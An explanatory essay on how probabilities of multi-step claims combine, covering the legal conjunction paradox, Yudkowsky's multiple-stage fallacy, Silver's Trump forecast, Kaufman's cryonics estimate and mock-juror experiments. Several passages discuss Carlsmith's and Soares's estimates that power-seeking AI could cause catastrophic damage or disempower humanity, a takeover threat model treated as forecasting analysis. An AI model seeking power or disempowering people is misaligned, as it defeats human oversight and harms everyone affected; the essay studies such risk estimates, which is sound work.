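Duty and breach are an extreme case. A driver cannot breach a duty of care he did not owe, so the probability of duty given breach is 100 percent. Suppose the jurors think it 80 percent likely that he owed the plaintiff a duty, and 60 percent likely that he owed it and breached it. Multiplying the two figures gives 48 percent, which would defeat the claim. The correct calculation multiplies the 60 percent for breach by the 100 percent for duty given breach, which gives 60 percent.

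The connection between negligence and causation is looser but still strong. Schwartz and Sober suppose that fault is 95 percent likely given that the defendant caused the damage. The whole claim then passes if causation is just over 52.63 percent likely, because 0.95 × 0.5263 is almost exactly 0.5. If the two elements were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 71 percent.

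A few elements are close to independent. To convict someone of being a felon in possession of a gun, a prosecutor must prove the possession and the earlier conviction, and neither is much evidence of the other. However, court records usually settle the conviction, so multiplying by its probability barely lowers the probability of the whole claim.

Dependence between the elements narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If jurors would still have some doubt about a later element after assuming the earlier ones, the whole claim is less likely than the first element alone. Schwartz and Sober acknowledge this, and they need Nance's point for the cases where a gap remains.

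### Judging elements separately as a policy

Other scholars accept the each element condition and defend its results. Charles Nesson argued in 1985 that the law, by design, does not have jurors multiply the probabilities of the elements. In his view, once jurors find an element probable, they should treat it as established despite their remaining doubts and go on to the next. The public can then take the verdict as a statement of what happened, and Nesson thought such verdicts would deter wrongdoing better than announcements of a probability.

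He also argued that this method picks out the most probable story. Suppose negligence is 70 percent likely, causation is 60 percent likely, and the two are independent. The plaintiff's story, which requires both, has a 42 percent chance of being true. That is higher than the chance of any single alternative: negligence without causation (28 percent), causation without negligence (18 percent), or neither (12 percent).

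But the defendant does not have to choose one alternative, since he wins if either element is false, and those possibilities add up to 58 percent. Schwartz and Sober add that Nesson's method does not always select the most probable story either. If each element is 60 percent likely and the defendant disputes only negligence, his story that he was careful is 40 percent likely, compared with 36 percent for the plaintiff's story. Relative plausibility theory, which has jurors compare the parties' explanations, has a related problem with how many alternatives the defendant may combine.

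Alex Stein offered an economic defense in 2001. He argued that courts aiming to deter carelessness should consider how likely a breach was before the event, when people were deciding how careful to be, but that they cannot find this out at a reasonable cost. He proposed that they instead use the probability that the plaintiff had a legal right as a correction to the probability of breach, and so leave it out of the multiplication. Allen and Lively answer that he gives no evidence that the correction is the right size. They also point out that in most negligence cases the judge decides as a matter of law whether there was a duty, so the probability of a duty is nearly always 0 or 1 and cannot provide the correction Stein needs.

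### Replacing the product rule

Clermont (2013), in *Death of Paradox*, keeps the each-element condition by replacing the arithmetic of classical probability with that of fuzzy logic, a many-valued logic in which a statement can be partly true. He argues that fuzzy logic fits standards of proof better. Partial truth differs from probability in that one might call a badly drawn circle 0.9 of a circle without meaning that there is a 90 percent chance it is a perfect one.

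In fuzzy logic, two statements joined by "and" are as true as the less true of the two. If fault is true to degree 0.6 and causation to degree 0.7, the whole claim is true to degree 0.6. A claim therefore meets the standard of proof whenever each of its elements does, however many there are. Clermont concludes that the paradox disappears and that courts were right to let jurors consider the elements separately.

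Taking the minimum makes sense for vague descriptions, but it can give the wrong answer when facts are uncertain. Imagine 100 trials in which two independent facts are in dispute, say that the light was red and that the victim's injury was new. If each is true in 60 of the trials, both are true in about 36. A court that took the minimum would put that number at 60, which is about 24 too many.

One of Clermont's examples mixes the two ideas. Tom is 60 percent likely to have caused an accident, and whoever caused it was 70 percent at fault. Clermont puts Tom's legal fault at 60 percent. Schwartz and Sober reply that he gets this figure by deciding that 70 percent fault is enough to count as fault, which changes the second number to 1. Ordinary multiplication then gives the same answer, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, without a new logic.

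Clermont also relies on belief functions, which let people leave some of their belief uncommitted when evidence is thin. A juror might give 0.5 to the claim that the driver was careless and 0.2 to the claim that he was careful, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. With ordinary probability, the juror would have to divide that 0.3 between the two claims. In a later article, *A Theory for Evaluating Evidence Against the Standard of Proof*, Clermont argues that ordinary probability hides this kind of ignorance. That is a serious reason to consider belief functions, but it does not remove the need to multiply. Under Dempster's rule, the usual way of combining belief functions that rest on independent evidence, support of 0.6 for each of two elements gives support of 0.36 for both together.

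### Whether agreement among jurors can replace multiplication

In *Conjunction and Aggregation* (2001), Saul Levmore tries to resolve the problem by considering the number of jurors. One of his arguments uses a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the members judge independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. Levmore infers that when a whole jury thinks negligence is 60 percent likely and causation 70 percent likely, the chance that both are true is much closer to 100 percent than to 42 percent.

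Allen and Lively object that jurors do not decide independently, since they hear the same evidence and judges encourage them to listen to one another and reach agreement. They also think that Levmore misapplies the theorem, because agreement among the jurors shows at most that 60 and 70 percent are the right estimates, and the product of those estimates is still 42 percent.

Levmore's argument from supermajorities is more promising. Many juries need at least nine of twelve votes, so the least convinced juror in the winning group may think an element only 51 percent likely while others are nearly certain. Levmore guesses that the nine jurors' estimates average about 75 percent. If two independent elements are each 75 percent likely, the probability that both are true is 56 percent, which is enough for the plaintiff. The voting rule could therefore make up for jurors' failure to multiply the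 probabilities.

Levmore's explanation depends on how far apart the jurors' estimates are. If the nine range only from 51 to 70 percent, their midpoint is about 60 percent and the product for two elements falls to 37 percent. Allen and Lively consider a narrow range more realistic, because the jurors have all sat through the same trial. Parties also tend to settle when the outcome looks clear, which leaves the close cases for trial. Even with Levmore's 75 percent, the product falls below half when there are more than two elements, to 42 percent for three and 32 percent for four. His explanation also cannot cover trials in which a judge alone decides the facts. Judges did so in about 30 percent of the tort, contract and property trials in the 75 largest American counties in 1996, and no one has suggested that they follow a different standard of proof.

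### The cost of letting a 36 percent claim win

Suppose a court found for every plaintiff whose claim was 36 percent likely. If the jurors' probabilities were accurate, Allen and Lively calculate, about 64 of every 100 verdicts would be wrong, all against defendants who should have won. Finding for the defendants instead would produce about 36 wrong verdicts, all against plaintiffs who should have won. If a claim had three independent elements, each 60 percent likely, finding for plaintiffs would produce about 78 wrong verdicts in every 100, and finding for defendants about 22. Clermont, who wants to keep the element-by-element rule, agrees that if the product rule applied, recovery on a 36 percent claim would be "not only unfair but inefficient".

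A legal system might accept the extra mistakes if it thought that turning away a deserving plaintiff was worse than making an innocent defendant pay. For a 36 percent claim, turning away the plaintiff would have to be at least 1.8 times as bad (64 divided by 36). But the civil standard of "more likely than not" makes most sense if the two mistakes are equally bad. A court that disagreed could lower the standard to 36 percent for everyone. The each element rule instead lowers it by an amount that depends on how many independent elements the claim has. If each element is 60 percent likely, adding a third raises the required ratio from 1.8 to 3.6, although the extra element doesn't make wrongly rejecting the claim twice as harmful.

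Other reasons for tolerating the rule are more practical. Levmore has suggested that it compensates plaintiffs for having to persuade several jurors of the same set of facts. Schwartz and Sober allow that if research showed that juries find for defendants too often, a verdict form that favored plaintiffs might offset the error. They are cautious about this because plaintiffs' lawyers often complain that long verdict forms confuse jurors and help the defense. Jurors may also find it easier to consider one element at a time than to estimate causation assuming negligence, damages assuming both, and so on.

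How much harm the rule does in practice depends on how often several elements are in real doubt. Levmore sampled cases from *Jury Verdicts Weekly*, which summarizes trial results, and found that 20 percent clearly turned on one issue and 30 percent on two or more. He could not classify the rest. Allen and Lively reviewed every case from the same three months of 1996 and concluded that at most 8 percent involved a single issue. Their figure makes the problem look common, but they counted every element that the defendant had not formally conceded, and the real argument at trial may have been about only one or two facts.

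Jurors may also avoid the problem on their own if they form a single story of what happened and ask whether it is probably true. They are then applying the whole claim condition, whatever the form in front of them looks like. Schwartz and Sober know of no study showing that plaintiffs with improbable claims win because each element passed. About 85 percent of American criminal trials end in a guilty verdict, but this could mean either that prosecutors bring strong cases or that jurors convict on the elements without considering the whole charge. States that give different instructions offer a natural experiment, and Schwartz and Sober advise against rewriting the instructions to fit a theory until someone has studied the results.

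## Steps that depend on one another: the first charge in the multiple-stage fallacy

Lawyers who treat negligence and causation as independent make a plaintiff's case look weaker than it is. Yudkowsky accuses forecasters of a similar mistake, and his main example is a prediction about Donald Trump.

### Six stages at 50 percent each

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the thinning of the field, the collection of delegates, and the party convention. According to Yudkowsky, Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage. Multiplying the six chances gives about 1.6 percent, and Silver's forecast was 2 percent, a figure that Morris (2016) also reports.

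By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that if he had a 50 percent chance of passing each of the remaining two, he had a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Yudkowsky suggested that this meant roughly a 90 percent chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80 percent chance of then winning the convention. Trump won the nomination.

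Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast in 2015 might not have been crazy. He objects that the forecast for the later stages assumed a Trump who had already survived four of them would be no stronger than the Trump of August 2015. The comparison with the markets exaggerates this error somewhat. By March, bettors knew how easily Trump had won the early contests and which rivals were left, while a forecaster in 2015 could only suppose that he had got through, without knowing how. The right figure for the last two stages, judged in advance, may have been below 74 percent, though it is hard to believe it was as low as 25.

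Correcting the last two stages would have raised the forecast to only 4.6 percent, with 50 percent for each of the first four stages and 74 percent for the last two together. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses Silver's own explanation that he had not built a real statistical model and should have started from 10 to 12 percent. Six equally likely stages give that result only if each is about 70 percent likely. Silver's early stages were therefore too low as well, and part of his mistake may have been unrelated to how he combined the stages.

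Yudkowsky thinks this kind of forecast usually goes wrong in three ways. First, people judge the later steps without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Second, they overlook routes to the outcome that skip some of the steps. Third, they avoid very high probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

### Two kinds of world

A forecaster can be right that each of six steps is 50 percent likely and still be wrong to multiply the six probabilities together. Suppose each step has an 80 percent chance of happening in a favorable world and a 20 percent chance in an unfavorable one, and the forecaster thinks we are equally likely to be in either. The forecaster then gives any one step a 50 percent chance, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6 percent.

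But all six steps have to happen in the same world. The correct method is to find the probability of the whole sequence in each kind of world and average the two:

0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ = 0.131

The true figure is 13.1 percent, more than eight times the naive one. The product rule gives the same answer if the forecaster learns from each step before judging the next:

| Step | Chance that the world is favorable, given the earlier steps | Probability of this step, given the earlier steps | Product so far | Product with 50% at every step |
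|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% | 34% | 25% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 76.5% | 26% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 79.1% | 20.6% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 79.8% | 16.4% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% | 1.6% |

After five successes the world is almost certainly favorable, so the sixth step has about an 80 percent chance of succeeding. After four successes, someone who reasons this way should give the last two steps a 64 percent chance of both succeeding, compared with 25 percent for someone who still treats each step as a coin toss.

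None of these steps causes another. They are independent within either kind of world, and are correlated only because the forecaster doesn't know which kind it is. A careful person could therefore look for a causal link between each pair of steps, find none, and wrongly conclude that it is safe to multiply the overall probabilities.

Dependence can also make the probability of all the steps lower than the product of their overall probabilities. Suppose the first step is 80 percent likely in one kind of world and 20 percent likely in another, the second step is the reverse, and the two kinds of world are equally likely. Each step is still 50 percent likely overall, but the probability of both is 16 percent, not the 25 percent that multiplying gives. Multiplying the overall figures gives too low an answer only when the same hidden facts tend to favor all the steps.

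Nate Soares, the reviewer who put the risk Carlsmith estimated above 77 percent, believes this is the usual situation. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that if the first surprising steps of a story come true, an underlying force probably caused them, and that force will make the remaining steps much more likely too. He thinks Silver missed such a force.

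Carlsmith replies that a good argument should include the common factor as a premise. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was a really effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability of that directly. In the two-worlds example, this means adding "the world is favorable" at 50 percent and then giving each of the six original steps 80 percent, for a product of 13.1 percent. The list now has seven steps, but the answer has gone up because the new step removes the dependence among the others. Carlsmith adds that the forecaster must also count the cases where Trump wins without being an effective campaigner. In the example, the matching cases are those where all six steps succeed in an unfavorable world, and they add only about 0.003 percentage points.

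### Supposing something and learning it

Even people who know they should assume the earlier steps hold may fail to do so. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see it happen. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested a simple version of this idea with Princeton undergraduates.

In one experiment, 60 students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election. A third of them first learned the real result in another state, then estimated the chance of the same result in the state they were judging. Another third only supposed the result in the other state, and the rest were told nothing about a second state. The average estimates were 64 percent for students who learned a result, 53 percent for those who supposed one, and 51 percent for the rest.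 The difference between the last two averages was not statistically significant.

The states in each pair had gone the same way 60 percent of the time, so the students who learned a result were about right on average. Those who only supposed it answered almost as if they had heard nothing. They were also less accurate than the first group on a standard scoring rule, and did no better than someone who answered 50 percent every time.

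Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a "deficit of imagination". They ask readers to imagine that lions are roaming their neighborhood and then estimate how likely other events would be. It is hard to predict what one would believe after such a discovery, because it would change so many other beliefs.

A forecaster who made the same error at five steps in a row, giving each 53 percent instead of 64 percent, would get a product of 4.2 percent instead of 10.7 percent. But the students supposed only one fact and did not work through a long argument. In two other experiments, students guessed what was on a hidden part of a card. Supposing again made them less accurate, but it did not lower their average estimates, and in one of the experiments it made their answers more extreme. The evidence that people move too little when they suppose something therefore comes mainly from the election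 experiment, where students supposed something much less strange than the arrival of AI systems that could overpower humanity.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, offers a further explanation. People's judgments about separate steps often come from the same general beliefs about the world, which are harder to revise than a single prediction. For example, someone may think advanced AI is far off because they expect technology to change slowly. If they imagine it arrives soon, they should become less sure that technology changes slowly, and so less sure that people would have time to respond to a dangerous system. But they may change only the date.

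The essay adds that people often estimate these probabilities because someone else disagrees with them. If that person's first three predictions come true, that is evidence that he or she understands the subject better. The essay compares this to a trader who bets against the stock market on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, on a different company each day, and loses money every time. By Thursday a sensible trader would be more reluctant to bet against the market again, even if each bet had a different rationale and he or she still couldn't see what was wrong with any of them.

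This argument is strongest when the list of steps comes from someone who made a specific prediction. It is weaker when a skeptic wrote the list, because the early steps coming true does not then show that anyone foresaw the whole sequence.

### What Carlsmith's premises have in common

The essay also includes a check for signs of dependence in the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers. For each of the 15 possible pairs of his six premises, the author calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers. It was positive in 13 pairs, meaning that reviewers who gave a higher probability to one premise tended to give a higher probability to the other. If the correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4 percent of the time.

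The author tells readers to put almost no trust in this calculation. The 15 correlations are not independent, because they come from the same few people answering the same six questions. The author also admits that the essay might not have included the opposite result. The analysis left out one reviewer and divided Soares's combined answers evenly among several premises, which gave him similar high figures for all of them.

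Even a sound version of the statistic would not show that any reviewer had made the error, because someone could be more worried than others at every step and still have taken the earlier premises fully into account. The correlations suggest that some common outlook affects several answers. The five reviewers in the earlier table who put the alignment premise at 65 percent or more all put disempowerment at 50 percent or more, while three of the five who gave alignment a lower figure put disempowerment at 30 percent or less. The essay suggests that both answers may depend on how suddenly a person expects AI capabilities to improve.

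Carlsmith accepts part of the criticism. In his replies to Soares, he says he had been thinking about revising his figures to allow for a closer connection between power-seeking that does a trillion dollars of damage and power-seeking that disempowers humanity. If this meant raising the probability of the disempowerment premise from 40 to 60 percent, the product of his estimates would rise from 5.1 to 7.7 percent.

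How closely those two premises are connected is an open empirical question. A trillion dollars of damage would show that AI systems were powerful and that existing defenses had failed, which makes disempowerment more likely. It would also frighten people, who might respond with bans or much stricter controls. Soares expects them to waste the warning, and points out that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead governments to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but notes that much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had a large effect on nuclear power. Soares also doubts that there would be a warning on this scale, because he thinks few systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone.

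For other pairs of premises, Carlsmith sees no obvious common cause. The difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. He thinks the most plausible connection is that one side of the debate may understand the whole subject better. If Yudkowsky, for example, turned out to be right about several of the early steps, that would be a reason to trust him more on the rest.

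### Kaufman's defense of his cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman listed about 30 things that could go wrong, from mistakes in the paperwork to the collapse of society, and combined their probabilities. He would sign up if the chance of success was at least 1 in 33. Yudkowsky called the page an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

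Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had not multiplied unconditional probabilities. A footnote to the original estimate says that each figure assumes none of the earlier failures has occurred. His probability that the cryonics company would go out of business, for example, covers only cases where society has not collapsed. He also thought it unlikely that reviving him as a computer simulation would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

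This answers the charge that Kaufman ignored dependence, but he may still have allowed too little for it. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that, on Kaufman's figures, it would be very surprising for a person to be frozen properly and kept frozen for long enough. If that did happen, it might be because cryonics had become popular and successful. Researchers would then be more likely to work on revival, and several later failures would become less likely. Kaufman agrees that it is "really hard" to fully take in a series of imagined surprises, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point about a recent AI estimate, arguing that calling the numbers conditional does not make them right.

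Kaufman still thinks dividing a prediction into steps is useful, and gives the example of a conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a process such as buying something online. If 40 percent of a shop's visitors look at a product, 25 percent of those put it in their basket, and 60 percent of those pay, the shop can expect 6 percent of visitors to buy. Kaufman says such estimates work much better than guessing the final rate directly.

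The example shows that there is nothing wrong with multiplying many steps. The shop measures the last rate among customers who already have something in their basket. They are keener than the average visitor, so the measured rate already reflects the dependence between steps. People forecasting AI have no such data and must imagine the earlier steps have happened to estimate the equivalent figure.

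A long list of steps does not always produce a low answer either. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman and five other people answered the same 24 questions, after he had explained that each one assumed success at all the earlier steps. Their estimates of the chance of success ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 65 percent. The highest estimate required an average probability of about 98 percent per step. Kaufman differed most from the others on a single factual question, whether present methods of freezing preserve enough of the brain. He put the chance that they do not at 95 percent, and the most optimistic participant put it at zero.

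### What the word "fallacy" applies to

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has joked that there is also a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the product rule is false. The rule is a theorem, so the product can be wrong only if at least one of the step probabilities is wrong. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have identified real mistakes, including failing to imagine what one would have learned by the time the earlier steps had happened. But he thinks many readers remember only the name of the fallacy.

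Byrnes's example shows that learning from earlier steps can make people either more or less worried about AI. Suppose a company discovers a problem with its AI systems only after it occurs, fixes it, and then does the same with a second problem and a third. The company fixed all three problems but prevented none of them, which is a reason to expect that it won't prevent the fourth either, and the fourth could be catastrophic. A company that had prevented all three would deserve more confidence.

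Yudkowsky's conclusion goes further than the mathematics. He says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises others not to. His post supports this advice with two examples, and in the second Kaufman had not committed the basic error. Kaufman rightly asked for more cases, successes as well as failures. One reader who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. That is only one person's memory, but it is evidence against giving up the method. *Multiple stages of fallacy* argues that the method gives systematically low answers, but its author had not seen good evidence of this from past forecasts.

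The word "fallacy" therefore fits a misuse of the method, not the method itself. To show that a forecaster has misused it, a critic has to identify a step whose probability should be higher once the earlier steps are assumed, and explain why. Soares does this when he argues that a system able to cause a trillion dollars of damage could probably disempower humanity as well.

This criticism can also have only a limited effect on Carlsmith's estimate. Even if the first three premises guaranteed the last three, his 2021 product would rise only from 5.1 to 20.8 percent. Soares's estimate is much higher, at 77 percent, mainly because he also disagrees about an earlier premise, that alignment will be much harder than building systems that merely look safe enough to use. He gives that premise a 95 percent probability, while Carlsmith gave it 40 percent.

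## Middling probabilities and how people combine steps: the experimental evidence

A forecaster who estimates each step assuming the earlier ones have happened can still get too low an answer if they are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Yudkowsky thinks this danger is greatest for people who have read a lot about overconfidence and learned to distrust an answer like 90 percent.

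### Twenty-four steps at 95 percent

Suppose a claim is 90 percent likely to be true, and someone divides it into 24 steps that must all hold. The person judges each step assuming the earlier ones hold, and gives every step 95 percent. The product is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 percent. To get 90 percent, the person would have to give each step about 99.6 percent, which is the 24th root of 0.9.

An answer of 95 percent sounds confident, but it allows a 5 percent chance of failure where the right figure is about 0.4 percent. The error grows with the length of the list:

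| Number of steps | Product if each step is at 95% | Level each step needs for a product of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| 6 | 73.5% | 98.3% |
| 12 | 54.0% | 99.1% |
| 24 | 29.2% | 99.6% |

Avoiding extreme numbers can also make the product too high. Someone who dislikes very low probabilities might give 10 percent to a step that deserves 1 percent, which multiplies the result by ten. In the 24-step example, one such step would more than cancel the shortfall from the other 23. The charge therefore applies mainly to arguments in which nearly every step deserves a high probability.

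Carlsmith's argument is not clearly of this kind. His two highest figures were 95 percent for the final premise and 80 percent for incentives, and changing both to 100 percent would raise his 2021 product only from 5.1 to 6.8 percent. He put the other four premises between 40 and 65 percent. A critic who thinks those four should be at least 90 percent has to show that the evidence about AI supports such numbers, because a general reluctance to give high probabilities would hardly explain an answer of 40 percent.

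### Whether people avoid high probabilities

There is some evidence that people's probability estimates are pulled toward the middle. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* describes a bias toward the "ignorance prior", the equal split that someone with no information would make among the listed possibilities. For a step that either happens or doesn't, that prior is 50 percent. In 2014 Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that making the analysts' probabilities more extreme removed much of the bias.

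Other experiments have found the opposite. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* found that people were overconfident. One reader of Yudkowsky's post saw no particular evidence that middling answers often cause trouble, and worried more about people trusting flimsy models too much.

A person can be underconfident about each step of an argument and overconfident about the whole. Someone who gives 95 percent to each of 100 steps that deserve 99.9 percent ends up with a product of 0.6 percent for a claim that is about 90 percent likely, and so is far too confident that the claim is false. Finding that people are overconfident about whole questions therefore does not refute Yudkowsky, nor does finding that they are underconfident about single questions prove him right about long lists.

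### What mock jurors do with the elements

Most people don't multiply the probabilities of the steps, at least when judging a lawsuit, although Yudkowsky's warning assumes that they do. Irvine's University of Chicago dissertation, *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (2024), reports four online experiments in which a buyer named Bill sues the seller of a house for fraud. The seller had described the house as in "excellent" condition, although he had paid for a temporary repair to a serious problem.

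In Study 1, Irvine gave 766 participants a claim with either two or four elements and also varied the strength of the buyer's evidence. Participants rated the buyer's overall case at 82 percent on average when the evidence was strong and 53 percent when it was weak. But the average rating was 66 percent with two elements and 68 percent with four, and about three-quarters of participants found for the buyer in both cases.

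The four-element claim included everything in the two-element claim and added to it, so it could not be more probable than the two-element claim. Irvine calculated that multiplying the probabilities would have lowered the average rating by at least 3.8 points. The data ruled out a drop that large.

In Study 2, all 93 participants read a weak case with four elements. Some received instructions that required a verdict for the buyer if he proved every element, while others received instructions that left room to reject his claim as a whole. In the first group, 57 percent found for the buyer, compared with 54 percent in the second. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect, but it found no sign that jurors notice the difference in wording that legal scholars argue about.

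The other two studies looked at how each person combined the elements. In Study 3, 251 people judged 12 versions of the case. Irvine gave them a probability for each of two elements and told them to treat the elements as independent. Someone who saw 60 and 70 percent might answer 65 (the average), 42 (the product), or repeat one of the two numbers. Irvine assigned each person to the rule that best matched their answers across all 12 cases, or to no rule if their answers were, on average, more than 10 points from every rule.

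Study 4 had 399 participants and used phrases such as "somewhat likely" instead of numbers. In one group, 124 people translated each phrase into their own number before judging the case.

| Rule closest to the person's answers | Study 3 (251 people) | Study 4, group using their own numbers (124 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the elements | 139 | 75 |
| Multiply the elements | 21 | 6 |
| Use the lower element | 20 | 16 |
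| Use the higher element | 8 | 9 |
| Use only the first, or only the second | 18 | 4 |
| No consistent rule | 45 | 14 |

More than half the people in each column averaged the probabilities, and fewer than one in ten multiplied them. A short lesson on probability helped a little. In Study 3, 16 of the 130 people who read it beforehand multiplied, compared with 5 of the 121 who read it afterward.

Four of the cases in Study 3 fell into the probability gap, where each of the two elements has a probability above 50 percent but the product of the two is below 50 percent. 68 percent of participants found for the buyer in all four cases, and 9 percent found against him in all four.

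Irvine does not claim that those verdicts were wrong, because the instructions were ambiguous about what the law required. The probability question was also ambiguous. Irvine asked for the probability that the buyer "has proven his overall case", and some participants may have thought they were being asked to rate the strength of his evidence. Averaging is a reasonable way to do that, but not to estimate the chance that two independent facts are both true.

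Averaging the probabilities of the steps can make a longer argument look stronger. If two independent steps are each 60 percent likely, the average is 60 percent and the product is 36 percent. Adding a third independent step at 90 percent raises the average to 70 percent and lowers the product to 32 percent. Someone who averaged Carlsmith's six premises would put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 64 percent.

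Experienced forecasters do not seem to make this mistake. The superforecasters' median answers to Carlsmith's six premises averaged about 50 percent, but their median for all six together was 1 percent. Irvine's results come from members of the public judging a lawsuit and may not hold for professional forecasters.

### Why direct judgments of the whole run high

Psychologists had found signs of the same tendency decades earlier. Irvine describes experiments that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, in which people chose between gambles on drawing marbles from an urn. Some gambles paid off after one successful draw, and others required several in a row. People overestimated their chances of winning the gambles that required several. If 90 percent of the marbles are red, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, is only 48 percent.

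The best-known example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1983 gave people a description of a woman named Linda. Many judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this can't be true. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. People also commit it when they average two unequal probabilities to estimate the chance that both claims are true. The average of 60 and 70 percent is 65 percent, which is higher than the probability of the less likely claim.

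A person can overestimate the probability of a conjunction without committing the conjunction fallacy, by giving an answer that is lower than the probability of either part but still too high. To detect this, a researcher needs to know the right answer, which can be calculated for marbles drawn from a known urn, but nobody knows it for most real questions.

In one example from R. W. Goldsmith's 1978 experiment with Norwegian law students, the police had found a cigarette lighter in a stolen car. The students estimated the probability that the lighter belonged to the defendant, the probability that he had left it there, and the probability that both were true. Their estimates for both were generally higher than the figure Goldsmith got by multiplying their separate estimates. The students may have overestimated the conjunction. But a defendant is much more likely to have left a lighter in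 the car if the lighter was his. If the students did not assume it was his when they estimated the probability that he had left it there, multiplying would give too low a figure even if all their estimates were correct.

The two biases can affect the same person. Suppose an argument has six steps, each 90 percent likely given the earlier ones, so the conclusion is 53 percent likely. A cautious forecaster gives every step 80 percent. Multiplying these estimates gives 26 percent, which is far too low, while judging the whole argument by a rough average of its steps gives 80 percent, which is far too high. A forecaster who compares the two answers can tell that something is wrong, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

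Each side in the AI debate can therefore accuse the other of a known error. Skeptics can say that a vivid story about AI taking over feels more probable than its steps allow, and believers can say that skeptics get too low a probability when they multiply the steps. Yudkowsky originally called the second error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because he had seen people divide an event into stages and cite the conjunction fallacy as a reason to give it a low probability.

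### Tests of dividing a question into parts

Few researchers have tested which error is larger by comparing forecasts made both ways with what actually happened. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum essay, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that only a handful of studies had compared divided forecasts with those of a control group that judged the whole. Some of the results favored dividing the question. Edmundson found in 1990 that people made better forecasts from a series of past figures when they estimated the long-term trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. But this is very different from multiplying the probabilities of six events. Lawrence and colleagues also warn that dividing a question can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if answering so many questions tires people out.

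*Conditioned assessment* studies come closer, because they use conditional probabilities. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, both directly and by way of a related event. The second method uses this formula:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B)

For example, a manager might put the chance of economic growth at 70 percent. She might then put the chance of meeting a sales target at 80 percent with growth and 30 percent without it. The chance of meeting the target is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65 percent. In the experiments, estimates calculated this way were more accurate than direct estimates, partly because they were less extreme.

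That benefit may not carry over to a chain of steps. The formula takes a weighted average, so its answer always falls between the two conditional probabilities (30 and 80 percent in the example). Multiplying the probabilities in a chain gives a product that can only stay the same or fall with each added step, so it tends to produce extreme answers.

Research on "unpacking" offers indirect support for Yudkowsky. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major branches, people should have moved the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. In a 1994 paper on support theory, Tversky and Koehler argued that people generally judge a possibility more likely when someone spells out the different ways it could happen.

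A multi-step argument lists the ways an outcome could fail to happen, since any step might be false. If unpacking works as Tversky and Koehler describe, that list should make failure seem more likely and so lower the product of the step probabilities. The prediction is plausible, but these experiments asked about lists of alternatives and did not test whether people who multiply steps make forecasts that are too low.

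### AI forecasters

AI models make such tests easier to run, because researchers can ask a model hundreds of questions in separate conversations. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent divide each of 500 questions about events in late 2025 into three to five smaller ones, which GPT-5 researched and forecast. Gemini 3 Pro then answered the main questions with or without this material. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.132 with the material and 0.141 without it (lower is better).

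This is the most direct evidence that dividing real forecasting questions can help, though it is not strong. The divided forecasts did better in 94.4 percent of the researchers' resamples of their data. But the model also received additional research, some of it gathered two days later, which may have helped more than the division. Nobody multiplied the smaller forecasts together, and Gemini 3 Pro could use them in any way.

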